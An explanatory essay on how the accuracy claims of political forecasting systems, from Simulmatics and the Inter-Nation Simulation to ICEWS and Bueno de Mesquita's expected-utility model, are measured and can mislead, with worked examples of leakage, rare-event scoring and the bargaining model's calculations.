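# Accuracy claims of earlier computer systems for political forecasting, and their lessons for AI advisers

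## How a forecasting system's accuracy is measured

Since about 1960, social scientists, defense contractors and government agencies have built computer systems to forecast political events, such as civil wars, the fall of governments and the terms of negotiated settlements. Each system uses a formal procedure, such as a set of equations or a simulation, to turn information about the present into a forecast. Builders and outside reviewers have argued about the accuracy of these systems for most of that time. This debate is newly useful because governments can now get strategic advice from AI models, whose developers also cite forecasting scores.

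A minister or a general who receives a computer's forecast usually cannot check the reasoning behind it. The equations are unfamiliar, the inputs may run to thousands of numbers, and the event has not happened yet. So the builder shows the system's past record instead, which is reasonable. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) imagine a policymaker who asks why, after one misleading estimate, anyone should trust the next. They argue that reviewing the single failure gives no good answer, but a record over many forecasts does, for example by showing that when the analysts wrote "almost certainly", the event followed about 90 percent of the time. But such a record is only as reliable as the procedure that produced it, and that procedure is seldom reported with it.

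Most of this history concerns three systems. One is the expected-utility model, which the American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed. It uses experts' estimates of what each party to a dispute wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares to forecast the outcome of the bargaining. The CIA was an early paying customer in the 1980s.

The Political Instability Task Force began in 1994 as the State Failure Task Force. Vice President Al Gore requested it, and academics ran it as consultants to the CIA (King and Zeng, 2001, *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*). With CIA funding, its members built a model that forecasts, two years ahead, which stable countries will suffer civil war, mass killing or the collapse of their political institutions.

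The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, or ICEWS, started in 2007 with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It forecasts rebellion, insurgency, ethnic or religious violence, domestic political crisis and international crisis in 167 countries over the coming six months, according to Lockheed Martin's *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, the contractor's own page on the system. ICEWS draws heavily on event data, which are records coded from news reports. A story about police breaking up a march becomes one row in a table, listing the date, actor, type of action, target and place. Scholars were compiling such tables by the 1970s, and in the 1990s software took over much of the reading of news reports.

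### Three kinds of record

A hindcast is a "forecast" of events whose outcome was already known when the builders made or ran the model. For example, they might give the model figures for 1987 and check whether it predicts the revolutions of 1989. A model that fails this test is probably poor, but passing proves less, because the builders can keep adjusting the model until it matches the past. The result is overfitting, which Ward describes in *Can We Predict Politics?* as sculpting a model to the data at hand, so that it may not describe any other data, including future data.

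In a holdout test, the builders fit the model (set its numerical weights) using only part of the past data, then score it on the rest. This shows whether the patterns carry over to cases not used in the fitting.

A live forecast is recorded before the outcome is known. It most closely resembles what a government is buying, but its great drawback is that a track record is slow to build. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues counted roughly three new episodes of instability a year worldwide in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, the task force's main published account of its model. At that rate, a live record covering 20 episodes takes about seven years to collect, and by then the builders may well have replaced the model.

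### Leakage

Holdout tests are therefore the usual compromise, but leakage can easily spoil them. Leakage occurs when information from the test cases, or from after the forecast date, reaches the model or influences its builders' choices, which makes the score too high. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected 20 reviews of errors in machine-learning research across 17 fields. All 20 reported leakage, affecting 329 papers in total.

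Some forms of leakage are crude, such as having no separate test data, but others are harder to spot. A model may use an input that is really the outcome under another name. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. A count of armed clashes could cause the same problem in a model of insurgency. A model may also learn from years later than the ones it is tested on. Revised statistics can cause a less obvious version of this problem. Agencies go on correcting economic figures for years, so a test that uses today's figures for 1993 gives the model information that nobody had in 1993. *Racing Horses* (Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt 2011) discusses this difficulty under the name of data vintages.

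The subtlest way for test data to influence a model is through its builders' choice of variables. Suppose a team tries a hundred variables on data from the whole period, keeps the four that work best, and then fits the weights using only the years before 1995. If the team tests the model on 1995 to 2004, those years have had no effect on the weights, but they have already helped determine which variables are in the model. Something close to this happened with the task force's model. Goldstone and colleagues asked how well an analyst with the model in 1994 would have done over the next decade, and they re-estimated the weights from earlier data for each year of the test. However, they had chosen the four variables by searching through data that ran to 2003, so no analyst in 1994 could have had that model.

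Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, a paper from one of the groups that built models for ICEWS, call a related problem "second-order overfitting". A team, even one acting in good faith, checks its score on the test data, changes the model, checks again, and ends up with a model tuned to that particular test. They think this is especially likely where cases are few, variables many and time series short, as is common in research on political instability. They prefer to guard against it by testing on data that did not exist when the model was being built.

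### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Even a clean test can produce a misleading number. In an invented set of 1,000 country-years, each covering one country for one year, 20 contain an onset, meaning that an episode of instability begins in a country that was stable before. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens, is therefore 2 percent. This is realistic, since Goldstone and colleagues found 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years, or 1.9 percent.

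If 20 of 1,000 cases are onsets of instability, a rule that always predicts stability is 98 percent accurate, but it is useless because it misses every onset. Human analysts can make a milder version of this mistake. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an analyst's essay in the CIA's journal, observes that forecasts of continuity usually come true, and that this success creates false confidence just where a break with the past would matter most.

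A more serious system might be right 80 percent of the time on both classes, onsets and stable years alike. Its results would look like this:

| | Onset followed | Stability followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate, often called recall or sensitivity, is the share of actual onsets that the system flagged in advance. Here it is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. The 196 flagged cases in which nothing happened are false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged cases in which the event happened, is 16 out of 212, or about 7.5 percent, so an official who acted on every flag would act needlessly more than nine times out of ten. Overall accuracy is 80 percent, well below that of the rule that never flags anything.

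The flags are still informative. An onset follows 7.5 percent of flagged cases and about 0.5 percent of unflagged ones, a fifteenfold difference. Acting on all 212 flags may be worthwhile if each one means that an analyst spends an extra week on a country, but not if it means evacuating an embassy.

A study of 25 countries by Tikuisis, Carment and Samy shows how overall accuracy can mislead when crises are rare. Crises occurred in about 6 percent of half-month periods, so always predicting "no crisis" would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Their model's accuracy usually exceeded 90 percent, but they reported that its precision and hit rate were not high or consistent enough.

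Precision also depends on the mix of cases in the test. Researchers who study rare events often compare all the onsets with a small sample of stable cases, since collecting data on thousands of quiet country-years is laborious. Tested on 20 onsets and only 60 stable cases, the same 80 percent system yields 16 hits and 12 false alarms, so its precision rises from 7.5 to 57 percent. The method is legitimate if researchers correct for the sampling afterwards. According to King (2005), in *State Failure*, the task force at first did not, and so published a risk of 0.72 for Brazil when its model implied 0.11.

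Most systems produce a probability or a risk score, and someone has to choose the level at which a score becomes a warning. Ward and colleagues showed how much this choice affects the results. They took a well-known model of civil war by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, designed to explain wars rather than forecast them, and applied it to the years 2000 to 2009, after its data ended. Civil wars began in 40 of the 1,310 cases. With the warning level at a probability of 0.5, the model caught 2 of these onsets and raised no false alarms. At 0.1 it caught 15 and raised 245 false alarms, and at 0.05 it caught 24 and raised 495. Overall accuracy was higher at 0.5 than at 0.1, 97 percent against 79 percent, even though the model missed 38 of the 40 wars at 0.5.

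The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures accuracy without requiring a choice of warning level. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen onset above a randomly chosen stable case. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the invented example there are 20 × 980 = 19,600 possible pairs of an onset and a stable case, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the model ranks the onset higher in 16,660 of them. Predicting stability everywhere does not earn a high AUROC, since a model that gives every case the same score gets 0.5. The AUROC also does not depend on the base rate. If the system in the table above produces only flags, and ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.80, which is respectable by most standards, even though its precision is 7.5 percent.

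The Brier score tests the probabilities themselves. For each case, take the gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for an onset, 0 for none), square it, and average over all cases:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect Brier score is zero, and forecasting 50 percent every time scores 0.25. When events are rare, nearly every forecaster scores well. A forecaster who knows only the base rate and predicts 2 percent for every country-year scores 0.0196. If the system in the table assigned the right probabilities to its two groups, 7.5 percent for flagged cases and 0.5 percent for the rest, it would score about 0.0188. Catching 16 of 20 onsets would thus improve the score by less than 0.001. A low Brier score for a model of coups or civil wars therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from predicting the base rate for the same cases.

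A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as forecast, so that about 80 percent of those given an 80 percent chance occur. Lehner and colleagues checked the calibration of ten published intelligence products by having readers translate the wording into probabilities. Of 34 events that the readers put at 80 percent, 28 occurred; of 15 put at 60 percent, 7 did. Calibration is desirable, but the forecaster in the invented example who says "2 percent" every time is also perfectly calibrated and cannot tell one country from another.

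Finally, 20 onsets is a small sample. A hit rate of 16 out of 20 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. Brandt and colleagues complained in 2011 that both the task force and ICEWS published their results without margins of error, so nobody could tell whether one model's apparent advantage over another was due to luck.

### Outcomes on a scale

Models of bargaining commonly place the possible outcomes of a negotiation, such as tariff rates, troop levels or election dates, on a numerical scale, say from 0 to 100. If a model forecasts 62 and the parties settle at 55, the forecast is right with a tolerance of 10 points but wrong with a tolerance of 5. A claim that such a model is "right 90 percent of the time" therefore has no definite meaning unless its builder states the tolerance, preferably before seeing the results.

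The alternative is to report the size of the misses. The mean absolute error is the average miss. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. These measures can disagree with a count of right answers. For example, one model might miss four settlements by 2, 2, 2 and 30 points, while another misses each by 6. With a tolerance of 5 points, the first model is right three times out of four and the second is never right. But the second has a lower mean absolute error, 6 against 9, and a much lower root mean squared error, 6 against about 15, so a government that fears one disastrous misjudgment would prefer it.

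Brandt and colleagues add that a forecast given as a single point doesn't show how uncertain it is. They fault Bueno de Mesquita's work, which uses inputs from experts, because they found no sign that he measured the experts' uncertainty or carried it through to the forecast.

### Questions for any accuracy figure

Lockheed Martin's page on ICEWS gives a forecast accuracy of "more than 80 percent" in one place and "greater than 90%" in another, without naming the measure used for either. A buyer would first want to know which cases these figures cover and who chose them. Leaving out doubtful cases is enough to make a system look more accurate than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline patients, who are the hardest for doctors to diagnose. They also contrast ordinary research, where the modeler has all the data from the start, with prediction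 contests, where a third party keeps the test cases hidden until the end.

A system's measured accuracy also depends on who scores its forecasts. Lehner and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political analysts misremember the probabilities they gave, shifting them 10 to 15 points toward what happened. Vague wording makes this worse, because "could occur" fits either outcome. For their study, Lehner and colleagues asked experts to judge whether each event had occurred without showing them the forecasts. In the forecasting tournament that Ward describes, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gave each question a checkable outcome and a fixed closing date, so that scoring did not depend on the forecaster's opinion.

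The benchmark is a simple rule that a system has to beat before it adds anything. For conflict onsets, it may be the base rate or a list of last year's trouble spots. For ongoing wars, it is "no change", which is hard to beat because most wars under way this month will still be under way next month. For negotiations, it might be the average of the parties' opening positions.

A final check is whether anyone wrote the forecast down before the event. Even forecasts made in advance can be hard to score, because a government that heeds a warning may prevent the event and make a good forecast look like a false alarm. Lehner and colleagues propose testing for this effect by having independent judges sort forecasts by whether they plausibly changed events, then comparing accuracy across the groups. They saw no sign of the effect in their own small sample.

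## Early simulations and crisis indicators, 1959 to the mid-1980s

The Simulmatics Corporation was one of the first companies to sell political forecasts made by computer. Ed Greenfield, a New York advertising man, founded it in February 1959, and its first significant client was John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign. Forecasters can build a track record relatively easily with elections, because the results are numerical and public within days. Even so, it is unclear how much the firm's success in 1960 proved.

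### The voter simulation of 1960

Simulmatics worked from old opinion polls. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, the psychologist Robert Abelson and their colleagues sorted voters into 480 types, such as working-class white Protestant women in northern cities. They pooled many polls because a single poll of 1,500 people would leave only about three in each type. They also grouped similar questions from different polls into issue clusters and recorded how many people of each type were for, against or undecided on each cluster.

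Pooling works only if people of a given type answer in much the same way from year to year. *Election Simulation* (1965), a review of the model in a European sociology journal, notes that response levels changed over time, although tests gave some sign that the changes were regular across voter types.

To simulate a vote, the modelers wrote equations that turned each type's past votes and opinions into a predicted split between the candidates. The computer then added up the types in proportion to their numbers in each state:

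Kennedy's share in a state = Σ (type's share of the state's voters) × (Kennedy's share within that type)

In an invented state with only three types of voters, Catholic Democrats are 30 percent of the electorate, and 90 percent of them back Kennedy. Protestant Democrats are 30 percent, and 70 percent of them back him. Protestant Republicans are 40 percent, and 10 percent of them back him. Kennedy gets 27 + 21 + 4 = 52 percent and wins. Kennedy was Catholic, and the modelers wanted to know what would happen if his religion dominated the campaign. If that cuts his support among Protestant Democrats from 70 to 60 percent, his total falls to 49 percent and he loses. The computer only does the arithmetic, so the forecast depends heavily on the modelers' judgment about how many people will desert their party.

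Some of these judgments were easy to miss. The equation for Protestant Republicans started from their votes in 1956, when Dwight Eisenhower won a landslide. *Election Simulation* points out that this built in an attraction toward Richard Nixon, Kennedy's opponent.

After the election, Pool, Abelson and Samuel Popkin compared the simulation with the actual returns in a book, *Candidates, Issues, and Strategies*, which reported on 32 Northern states. One measure was the correlation between simulated and actual results by state. This shows whether Kennedy did best in the states where the simulation had him doing best, but not whether the simulation got his level of support right. Suppose a model gives a candidate 44, 49 and 54 percent in three states, and the true figures are 49, 54 and 59. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet every forecast is five points too low and the model predicts the wrong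 winner in the second state. The root mean squared error, which the review also discusses, would show the five-point error.

The 480 types might also have contributed little to a high correlation. According to *Election Simulation*, 45 percent of Americans identified as Democrats and 31 percent as Republicans in 1960, so party alone determined many votes. A fair test would measure how much better the simulation did than a simple benchmark, such as each state's 1956 vote adjusted for its number of Catholics.

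A forecast of what would happen *if* religion dominated the campaign is also hard to judge. If it fails, its builders can say that religion did not dominate. If they ran the simulation under several assumptions, they can also wait for the result and publicize the run that fits.

Even if the simulation influenced Kennedy, that would not show it was accurate. Simulmatics wanted to convince the campaign that speaking up for civil rights would help it win, and its analysis supported that conclusion. A candidate with ordinary advisers could have reached the same position. The historian Jill Lepore, who told the company's story in *If Then* (2020), considers most of the program's results common sense.

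The publicity was still very good for business. *Harper's Magazine* ran an article on the firm's part in Kennedy's victory by a supposed freelance writer who worked for Simulmatics, and in 1961 the company sold shares to the public. By 1966 it had a contract with ARPA (now DARPA) to study the sympathies of South Vietnamese villagers. Most of its employees there spoke no Vietnamese and relied on students from the University of Saigon to talk to the villagers. After complaints accumulated, ARPA ended all the firm's projects, and the company closed in 1970. However good the firm's 1960 record was, it concerned American voters, whom pollsters had been questioning for years, and was no evidence that the firm could assess opinion in a Vietnamese village.

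### Re-running the crisis of 1914

International crises are much harder to score than elections, because they are few and no two are alike. One way around this is to re-run a past crisis and see whether it unfolds the same way. Researchers at Northwestern University tried this with the Inter-Nation Simulation (INS), which Harold Guetzkow and his colleagues had developed. In it, people play the leaders of imaginary countries. They divide their countries' resources among consumption, investment and defense, and trade and negotiate with one another. Fixed formulas determine the consequences, which become the starting point for the next round.

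Hermann and Hermann's *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (1967) describes two simulation runs from the summer of 1961, funded by the US Navy. Students played the leaders of five disguised countries that represented the great powers of 1914. Each player received an invented international history, a statement of their country's policies, a personality sketch and a set of real diplomatic messages from the summer of 1914 with identifying details masked.

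Preparing these materials took a lot of judgment. For France, the Hermanns included Philippe Berthelot because he was in effect running the foreign ministry while its leaders were away in Russia, though he had no formal power to bind his government. For Austria-Hungary, they chose the army chief, Conrad, over the aged emperor, partly because more had been written about Conrad. They drew up the personality sketches by counting traits in a small sample of documents about each man. Nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same traits, so the Hermanns called the results tentative.

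Besides asking whether war broke out, the Hermanns compared the players' messages with the documents of 1914. Coders scored the messages for hostility and for statements about each side's capability, and the Hermanns used statistical tests to compare the patterns with those in the documents. Here they did check the coders against each other, and agreement was 0.82 for hostility and 0.83 for capability on a scale where 1 is perfect.

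But how much a match meant depended on what the researchers chose to include and report. The simulation left out Serbia, the country on which Austria-Hungary first declared war. One test on the historical data for the five great powers gave a statistically significant result, but when the political scientist Dina Zinnes ran a similar test with Serbia included, the result was not significant. The Hermanns also had players draw maps of their imaginary world, to see how far apart they placed friends and enemies. The results were ambiguous, and the Hermanns included them in their report to the Navy but left them out of the article.

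The disguise was not perfect either. In a questionnaire, players compared the simulation with a list of historical events, and some saw a resemblance to the First World War. Near the end of one run, a messenger seems to have suggested the parallel to several players. Six of the nine messengers, who carried notes between the countries and so saw more of what was happening, noticed it themselves. This is an early case of leakage, through people instead of data, because a student who recognizes 1914 also knows how it ended. However, the questionnaire probably exaggerated the problem, because it listed the First World War as an option and most players ticked several events.

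Two runs could not settle much. If each had an even chance of ending in war, both would do so a quarter of the time. The Hermanns wrote that two runs could only illustrate what a larger program might do. They were unsure whether to publish at all, but went ahead because other writers were already discussing the runs and the Navy had no copies left of the original 1963 report, "Validation Studies of the Inter-Nation Simulation". In 1967 they cautioned that they had mainly examined a way of evaluating simulations and had not directly validated this one.

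Later users of the same technique had somewhat more evidence for it. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool*, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong re-ran five real conflicts with the parties disguised and found role-playing more accurate than expert opinion.

### Replacing the players with rules

Simulations with human players are slow and expensive, so they cannot be run very often. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, replaced the players with decision rules and let a computer play every country. He generated 24 imaginary worlds of five countries each. He tested how three national attributes related to fourteen kinds of behavior in both real and simulated countries. His program's results matched the real world in about two-thirds of these relationships, while those of the original INS, with its human players, matched in just under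 half.

This was more demanding than the re-run of 1914 because it used many cases and put two models through the same test. Still, "just under half" is hard to interpret without knowing how often a model would match by chance. If a match required only that a relationship run in the right direction, up or down, random guessing would produce a match about half the time.

Bremer also had to decide how much real time one round of the simulation represented. When he counted a round as one year, his simulated worlds changed much faster than Western countries had in recent years. When he counted it as a decade, the fit was better, and he concluded that the model suited long trends more than short-term changes. That may be a sensible reading, but he reached it by trying two timescales and comparing the results. A forecaster has to choose the timescale beforehand, and a model whose rounds each represent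 about ten years is of little use for warning of a crisis next month.

The INS researchers took validation seriously. Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, called this one of the project's great strengths and listed more than a dozen papers on validation. On his account, a simulation consists of the real system it is meant to represent, a simplified representation of that system, and the rules by which the representation operates, and changing any of these creates a new simulation. The INS had many variants by then, so a good result for one version could not simply be credited to another.

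### DARPA's crisis indicators

The simulations produced imaginary events for comparison with real ones. In the 1970s, DARPA also paid for a more direct approach, which was to look for signs of trouble in data on real events. One of the main early collections of this event data was the World Event/Interaction Survey, which Charles McClelland created with DARPA money. According to the American political scientist Philip Schrodt, the survey focused on forecasting crises.

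DARPA's Cybernetics Technology Office used this kind of data in its Early Warning and Monitoring System. Intelligence analysts could use it to look up what countries had done to one another, follow indicators from day to day and get warnings of conflict. A related project aimed to add indicators of developments inside countries, since the existing ones covered only relations between them.

A warning indicator of this type has to compare current events with what is normal for the countries involved. Two old rivals may exchange ten threats in an ordinary week, while two threats between friendly neighbors might be alarming. The designer therefore sets a normal level for each pair of countries and decides how far above it the count must rise to trigger a warning.

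Daily monitoring makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose analysts watch 100 pairs of countries, and each pair crosses its warning level on 1 percent of ordinary days. That gives about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If ten real crises begin that year and the system catches nine, its hit rate is 90 percent but its precision is only about 2.4 percent. An analyst who tests the indicator only on the ten known crises will correctly report the 90 percent hit rate but won't count the false alarms, because they happened on days the test left out.

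Delay was a second problem, and a hindcast cannot reveal it because a test on past data has the whole file of events from the start. A system in live use has only the events that people have already read about in a newspaper and coded by hand. In the crisis of 1914, for example, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, a month after the assassination that set off the crisis, and Germany declared war on Russia four days later. If coding took three weeks, an analyst on July 28 would have had events only up to July 7.

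Schrodt reports that in the 1980s a group at the US National Security Council tried and failed to have people code major newspapers in near real time. Work on event data then continued mainly as academic research, with support from the National Science Foundation, until DARPA returned to the approach with ICEWS.

### Who did the checking

Through 1985, builders usually validated their own systems, and usually after the event. Guetzkow, who led the development of the INS, was also the principal investigator of the 1914 study and the Hermanns' mentor, and his project supported Bremer's work. Outsiders who wanted to check a result often needed the builders' help. *Election Simulation*, for instance, cites a letter from Pool for its claim that giving each state its electoral weight would not have changed the Simulmatics results much. None of this suggests bad faith, and the Hermanns and Bremer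 were frank about the weaknesses of their work, but the builders still decided which comparisons to make.

Comparison with a simple benchmark was also rare, although researchers understood the need for it. In teaching, another common use of the INS, researchers compared it with cheaper methods such as case studies, and the few studies that Thorson had seen did not find it clearly superior. For forecasting, Hermann, Phillips and Thorson (1973), in *Theories and Forecasting in International Relations*, an ARPA-supported conference paper, argued that beating chance may be the wrong standard and that a forecast's user should also ask what other forecasting methods are available. They added that the accuracy needed depends on the use. A scholar studying how often rival alliances interact may be content with a modest fit, but a government would need a far better one before signing an arms treaty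 based on an estimate of how many missile launchers the other side could build undetected.

The same paper set aside forecasts that only extend past trends, because they do little to test a theory. That was reasonable for scholars who wanted to explain international politics, but a government buying forecasts needs a simple benchmark, such as a trend line.

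## How the expected-utility model of political bargaining works

In the early 1980s DARPA also backed the expected-utility model, which needed no event data. In a June 1984 letter, one of the agency's research managers wrote that the project had been among the last and most successful in its "political methodologies program". Bueno de Mesquita (2011) quotes the letter in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*. In the quoted part, the manager praises the model's performance on both past and live cases but gives no numbers.

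The model's first prominent use was in 1979, when the State Department asked academics who knew India, including Bueno de Mesquita, how some maneuvering in its parliament would turn out. He listed the main players, scored each one from his own knowledge of the country, and entered the scores into a university mainframe. Government users later knew the software as Policon.

The model is meant for disputes in which a limited number of parties bargain over how much of something will happen, and may coerce one another. Bueno de Mesquita does not expect it to work where market forces alone decide the outcome, and he expects it to do less well where the same parties meet so often that they trade favors across issues. The equations contain nothing about any particular country. Eric Jesse used a model of this type in his dissertation for RAND's graduate school, *Forecasting the Future of Iran* (2011).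 He considered the lack of country-specific content a strength because it reduces bias, though he expected critics to call it the main flaw.

### What the experts supply

The analyst first represents the dispute as a line, usually from 0 to 100, with an extreme outcome at each end. Experts on the country then list everyone with a stake in the issue and give each of them three numbers. Özdamar's *An Application of Expected Utility Modeling and Game Theory in IR* (2019) describes how this works in practice.

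- **Position** is what the actor is asking for now, which may differ from what it would most like and from what it expects to get. In a study of the disarmament of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the British government stood at 90, although total disarmament, at 100, would have suited it best.
- **Clout** is the influence the actor could have on this issue if it tried as hard as it could. The strongest actor gets 100 and the experts score the others against it. In the same study the IRA had 100, the British government 80 and a unionist party 2.
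- **Salience** is the priority the actor gives the issue. A score of 90 or more means that hardly anything matters more, 50 to 60 that it is one of several important issues, and 10 to 20 that it is minor. In a study of Afghanistan's economic system after the fall of the Taliban, Osama bin Laden scored 99 and neighboring Uzbekistan 20.

Suppose a government is deciding how far to cut its fuel subsidy, on a scale from 0 (no cut) to 100 (abolition). Three actors influence the decision. The formulas below use salience as a fraction, so a salience of 50 becomes 0.5.

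| Actor | Position | Clout | Salience | Weight (clout × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling party | 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Finance ministry | 40 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| Foreign lender | 100 | 80 | 0.8 | 64 |

The ruling party has the most clout but the least weight, because it is only half interested. These numbers already allow a rough forecast, the weighted mean:

Weighted mean = Σ (weight × position) / Σ weight = (0 + 2,160 + 6,400) / 168 ≈ 51

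### The weighted median

Bueno de Mesquita's model starts from the weighted median of the actors' positions. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that if a committee's options lie along one line, and every member prefers options nearer to their own position, the median member's position beats any alternative in a head-to-head vote. Wise and Efird, in *Toward the Integration of Policymaking Models and Economic Models*, explain the weighted version, for actors of unequal strength. The weighted median is the position with at least half of the total weight at or to its left and at least half at or to its right.

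In the subsidy dispute, half the total weight is 84. The ruling party, furthest to the left, has a weight of 50. Adding the ministry's weight brings the running total to 104, which passes 84, so the weighted median is the ministry's position, 40. If the lender proposed 60 instead, the party and the ministry would oppose it with a combined weight of 104 against 64.

A forecast based on the median depends heavily on where the expert places the middle actor. If the expert had put the ministry at 55, the median would have moved to 55 as well. If the expert had instead put the lender at 70 rather than 100, the mean would have fallen from 51 to about 40, but the median would not have changed.

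### Whether to challenge

Black's theorem describes formal votes, in which the larger side always wins. In most political bargaining nobody counts votes, and a weaker side sometimes prevails. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, each actor therefore decides whether to challenge each of the others, which means demanding that the other actor adopt the challenger's position.

This decision depends partly on the challenger's chance of winning, which comes from the support each side could expect. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011), pieced the formula together from his publications. For each actor, including the two in the contest, take the difference between its distances to the two rival positions and multiply by its weight. Then:

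P = (total for actors nearer the challenger) / (total for all actors)

If the ministry challenges the lender, the rival positions are 40 and 100. The ruling party and the ministry are each 60 points closer to 40, and the lender is 60 points closer to 100:

P = (50 × 60 + 54 × 60) / (50 × 60 + 54 × 60 + 64 × 60) ≈ 0.62

An actor with only a weak preference between two sides adds less support to the side it prefers. In a contest between the ruling party at 0 and the lender at 100, the ministry is only 20 points closer to the party, so it adds 54 × 20 to the party's side instead of 54 × 60. The party's chance of winning is then about 0.49.

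The challenger next compares what it expects from challenging with what it expects from leaving the other actor alone. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, gives both formulas for the original model:

EU(challenge) = S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S) × U(win)

EU(no challenge) = Q × U(same) + (1 − Q) × [T × U(better) + (1 − T) × U(worse)]

EU stands for expected utility, the average value of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The other symbols are:

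- **S**, the target's salience, which doubles as the probability that it resists. A target that cares little about the issue will probably give in without a fight.
- **P**, the probability that the challenger wins if the target resists.
- **U(win)** and **U(lose)**, the value to the challenger of converting the target and of having to adopt the target's position.
- **Q**, the probability that the target stays where it is if nobody challenges it. Bueno de Mesquita sets this at 0.5 unless he has independent evidence.
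- **U(same)**, **U(better)** and **U(worse)**, the value to the challenger if an unchallenged target stays put, moves in a helpful direction or moves in a harmful one.
- **T**, the probability that a move by the target helps the challenger.

The value of T follows from an assumption about motives. In *Predicting Politics* (2002), Bueno de Mesquita argues that decision makers care about policy but also want credit for helping to make the winning deal, so they may shift without any pressure. The model assumes that they shift toward the median. If the target is on the far side of the median from the challenger, any shift brings it closer to the challenger, and T is 1. If the target is between the challenger and the median, a shift takes it further away, and T is 0. If the challenger is between the target and the median, the result depends on how far the target moves. Here Bueno de Mesquita treats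 improvement and worsening as equally likely. Scholz and colleagues instead assume that the target moves to the median, and compare its distance from the challenger before and after.

The utilities depend on distance. In the version that Scholz and colleagues rebuilt, d is the distance between the two actors divided by the distance between the two most extreme actors, and r measures the challenger's attitude to risk:

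U(win) = 2 − 4 × (0.5 − 0.5d)^r

U(lose) = 2 − 4 × (0.5 + 0.5d)^r

U(same) = 2 − 4 × 0.5^r

For an actor that is neutral about risk, r is 1, and the three values reduce to 2d, −2d and 0. The program estimates each actor's r itself rather than asking the experts. It first runs every calculation with r = 1 and adds up, for each actor, how much all the others would expect to gain by challenging it. An actor with a low total has apparently chosen a safe position, so the program treats it as cautious and gives it an r of up to 2. It treats an actor with a high total as a risk-taker and gives it an r as low as 0.5. The program then repeats the calculations with the new values.

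Differences in r also explain why the model makes four calculations for each pair. In a dispute between the ministry and the lender, the ministry estimates what challenging the lender would be worth to itself and what challenging the ministry would be worth to the lender. The lender makes the same two estimates. Both know everyone's position, clout and salience, but neither knows how the other sees the risks, so their estimates can differ and one may mistakenly challenge the other.

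### One challenge worked through

To keep the arithmetic short, let every r be 1, so that the four calculations reduce to two. The ministry and the lender are 60 points apart on a line of 100, so d is 0.6, U(win) is 1.2 and U(lose) is −1.2. The lender's salience is 0.8. For the ministry:

EU(challenge) = 0.8 × [0.62 × 1.2 + 0.38 × (−1.2)] + 0.2 × 1.2 ≈ 0.47

If the ministry does nothing, the lender may shift toward the median, which is the ministry's own position, so T is 1. The reconstructed formula for U(better) gives 0.6 here:

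EU(no challenge) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

The difference is about 0.17. It is positive, so the ministry challenges the lender.

For the lender the odds are reversed, and the ministry, with a salience of 0.9, is more likely to resist:

EU(challenge) = 0.9 × [0.38 × 1.2 + 0.62 × (−1.2)] + 0.1 × 1.2 ≈ −0.14

The ministry is already at the median and would stay there if left alone, so doing nothing is worth 0 to the lender. Challenging is worth 0.14 less than doing nothing, so the lender makes no challenge of its own.

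The signs and sizes of the two results determine what happens next:

| Net value of challenging | Result |
|---|---|
| Positive for both | Conflict, with an uncertain outcome |
| Positive for one, negative but smaller in size for the other | Compromise: the weaker actor moves part of the way |
| Positive for one, negative and larger in size for the other | The weaker actor gives in completely |
| Negative for both | Stalemate: nobody moves |

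The ministry's 0.17 is larger than the lender's 0.14, so the two compromise. The lender moves by the distance between their positions multiplied by the ratio of its value to the ministry's. That ratio is 0.81 when calculated from the unrounded values, so the lender moves about 49 points, from 100 to 51.

The size of this move depends on modelling choices unrelated to fuel subsidies. Bueno de Mesquita set Q at 1 in a 1985 paper and at 0.5 in later work. With Q at 1, the ministry expects nothing from waiting, its net value rises to 0.47, and the lender moves only to about 82. The scale of the utilities also matters. The lender ends up at 40 whether it loses a fight or moves there on its own, but the reconstruction values the first outcome at 1.2 and the second at 0.6.

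### From round to round

An actor may receive several offers in one round. It prefers the best one, but stronger actors can enforce their demands, and between equally enforceable offers it takes the one that requires the smallest move. Every actor that has accepted an offer then shifts its position. The program recalculates the median, the chances of winning and the attitudes to risk, and the next round begins.

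In the subsidy dispute, the ministry also has the advantage over the ruling party, and the same calculation moves the party from 0 to about 23. If the party and the lender both accept the ministry's terms, the three actors start the second round at 23, 40 and 51. The weighted mean has fallen from 51 to 39, but the median is still 40, which could be calculated before any bargaining.

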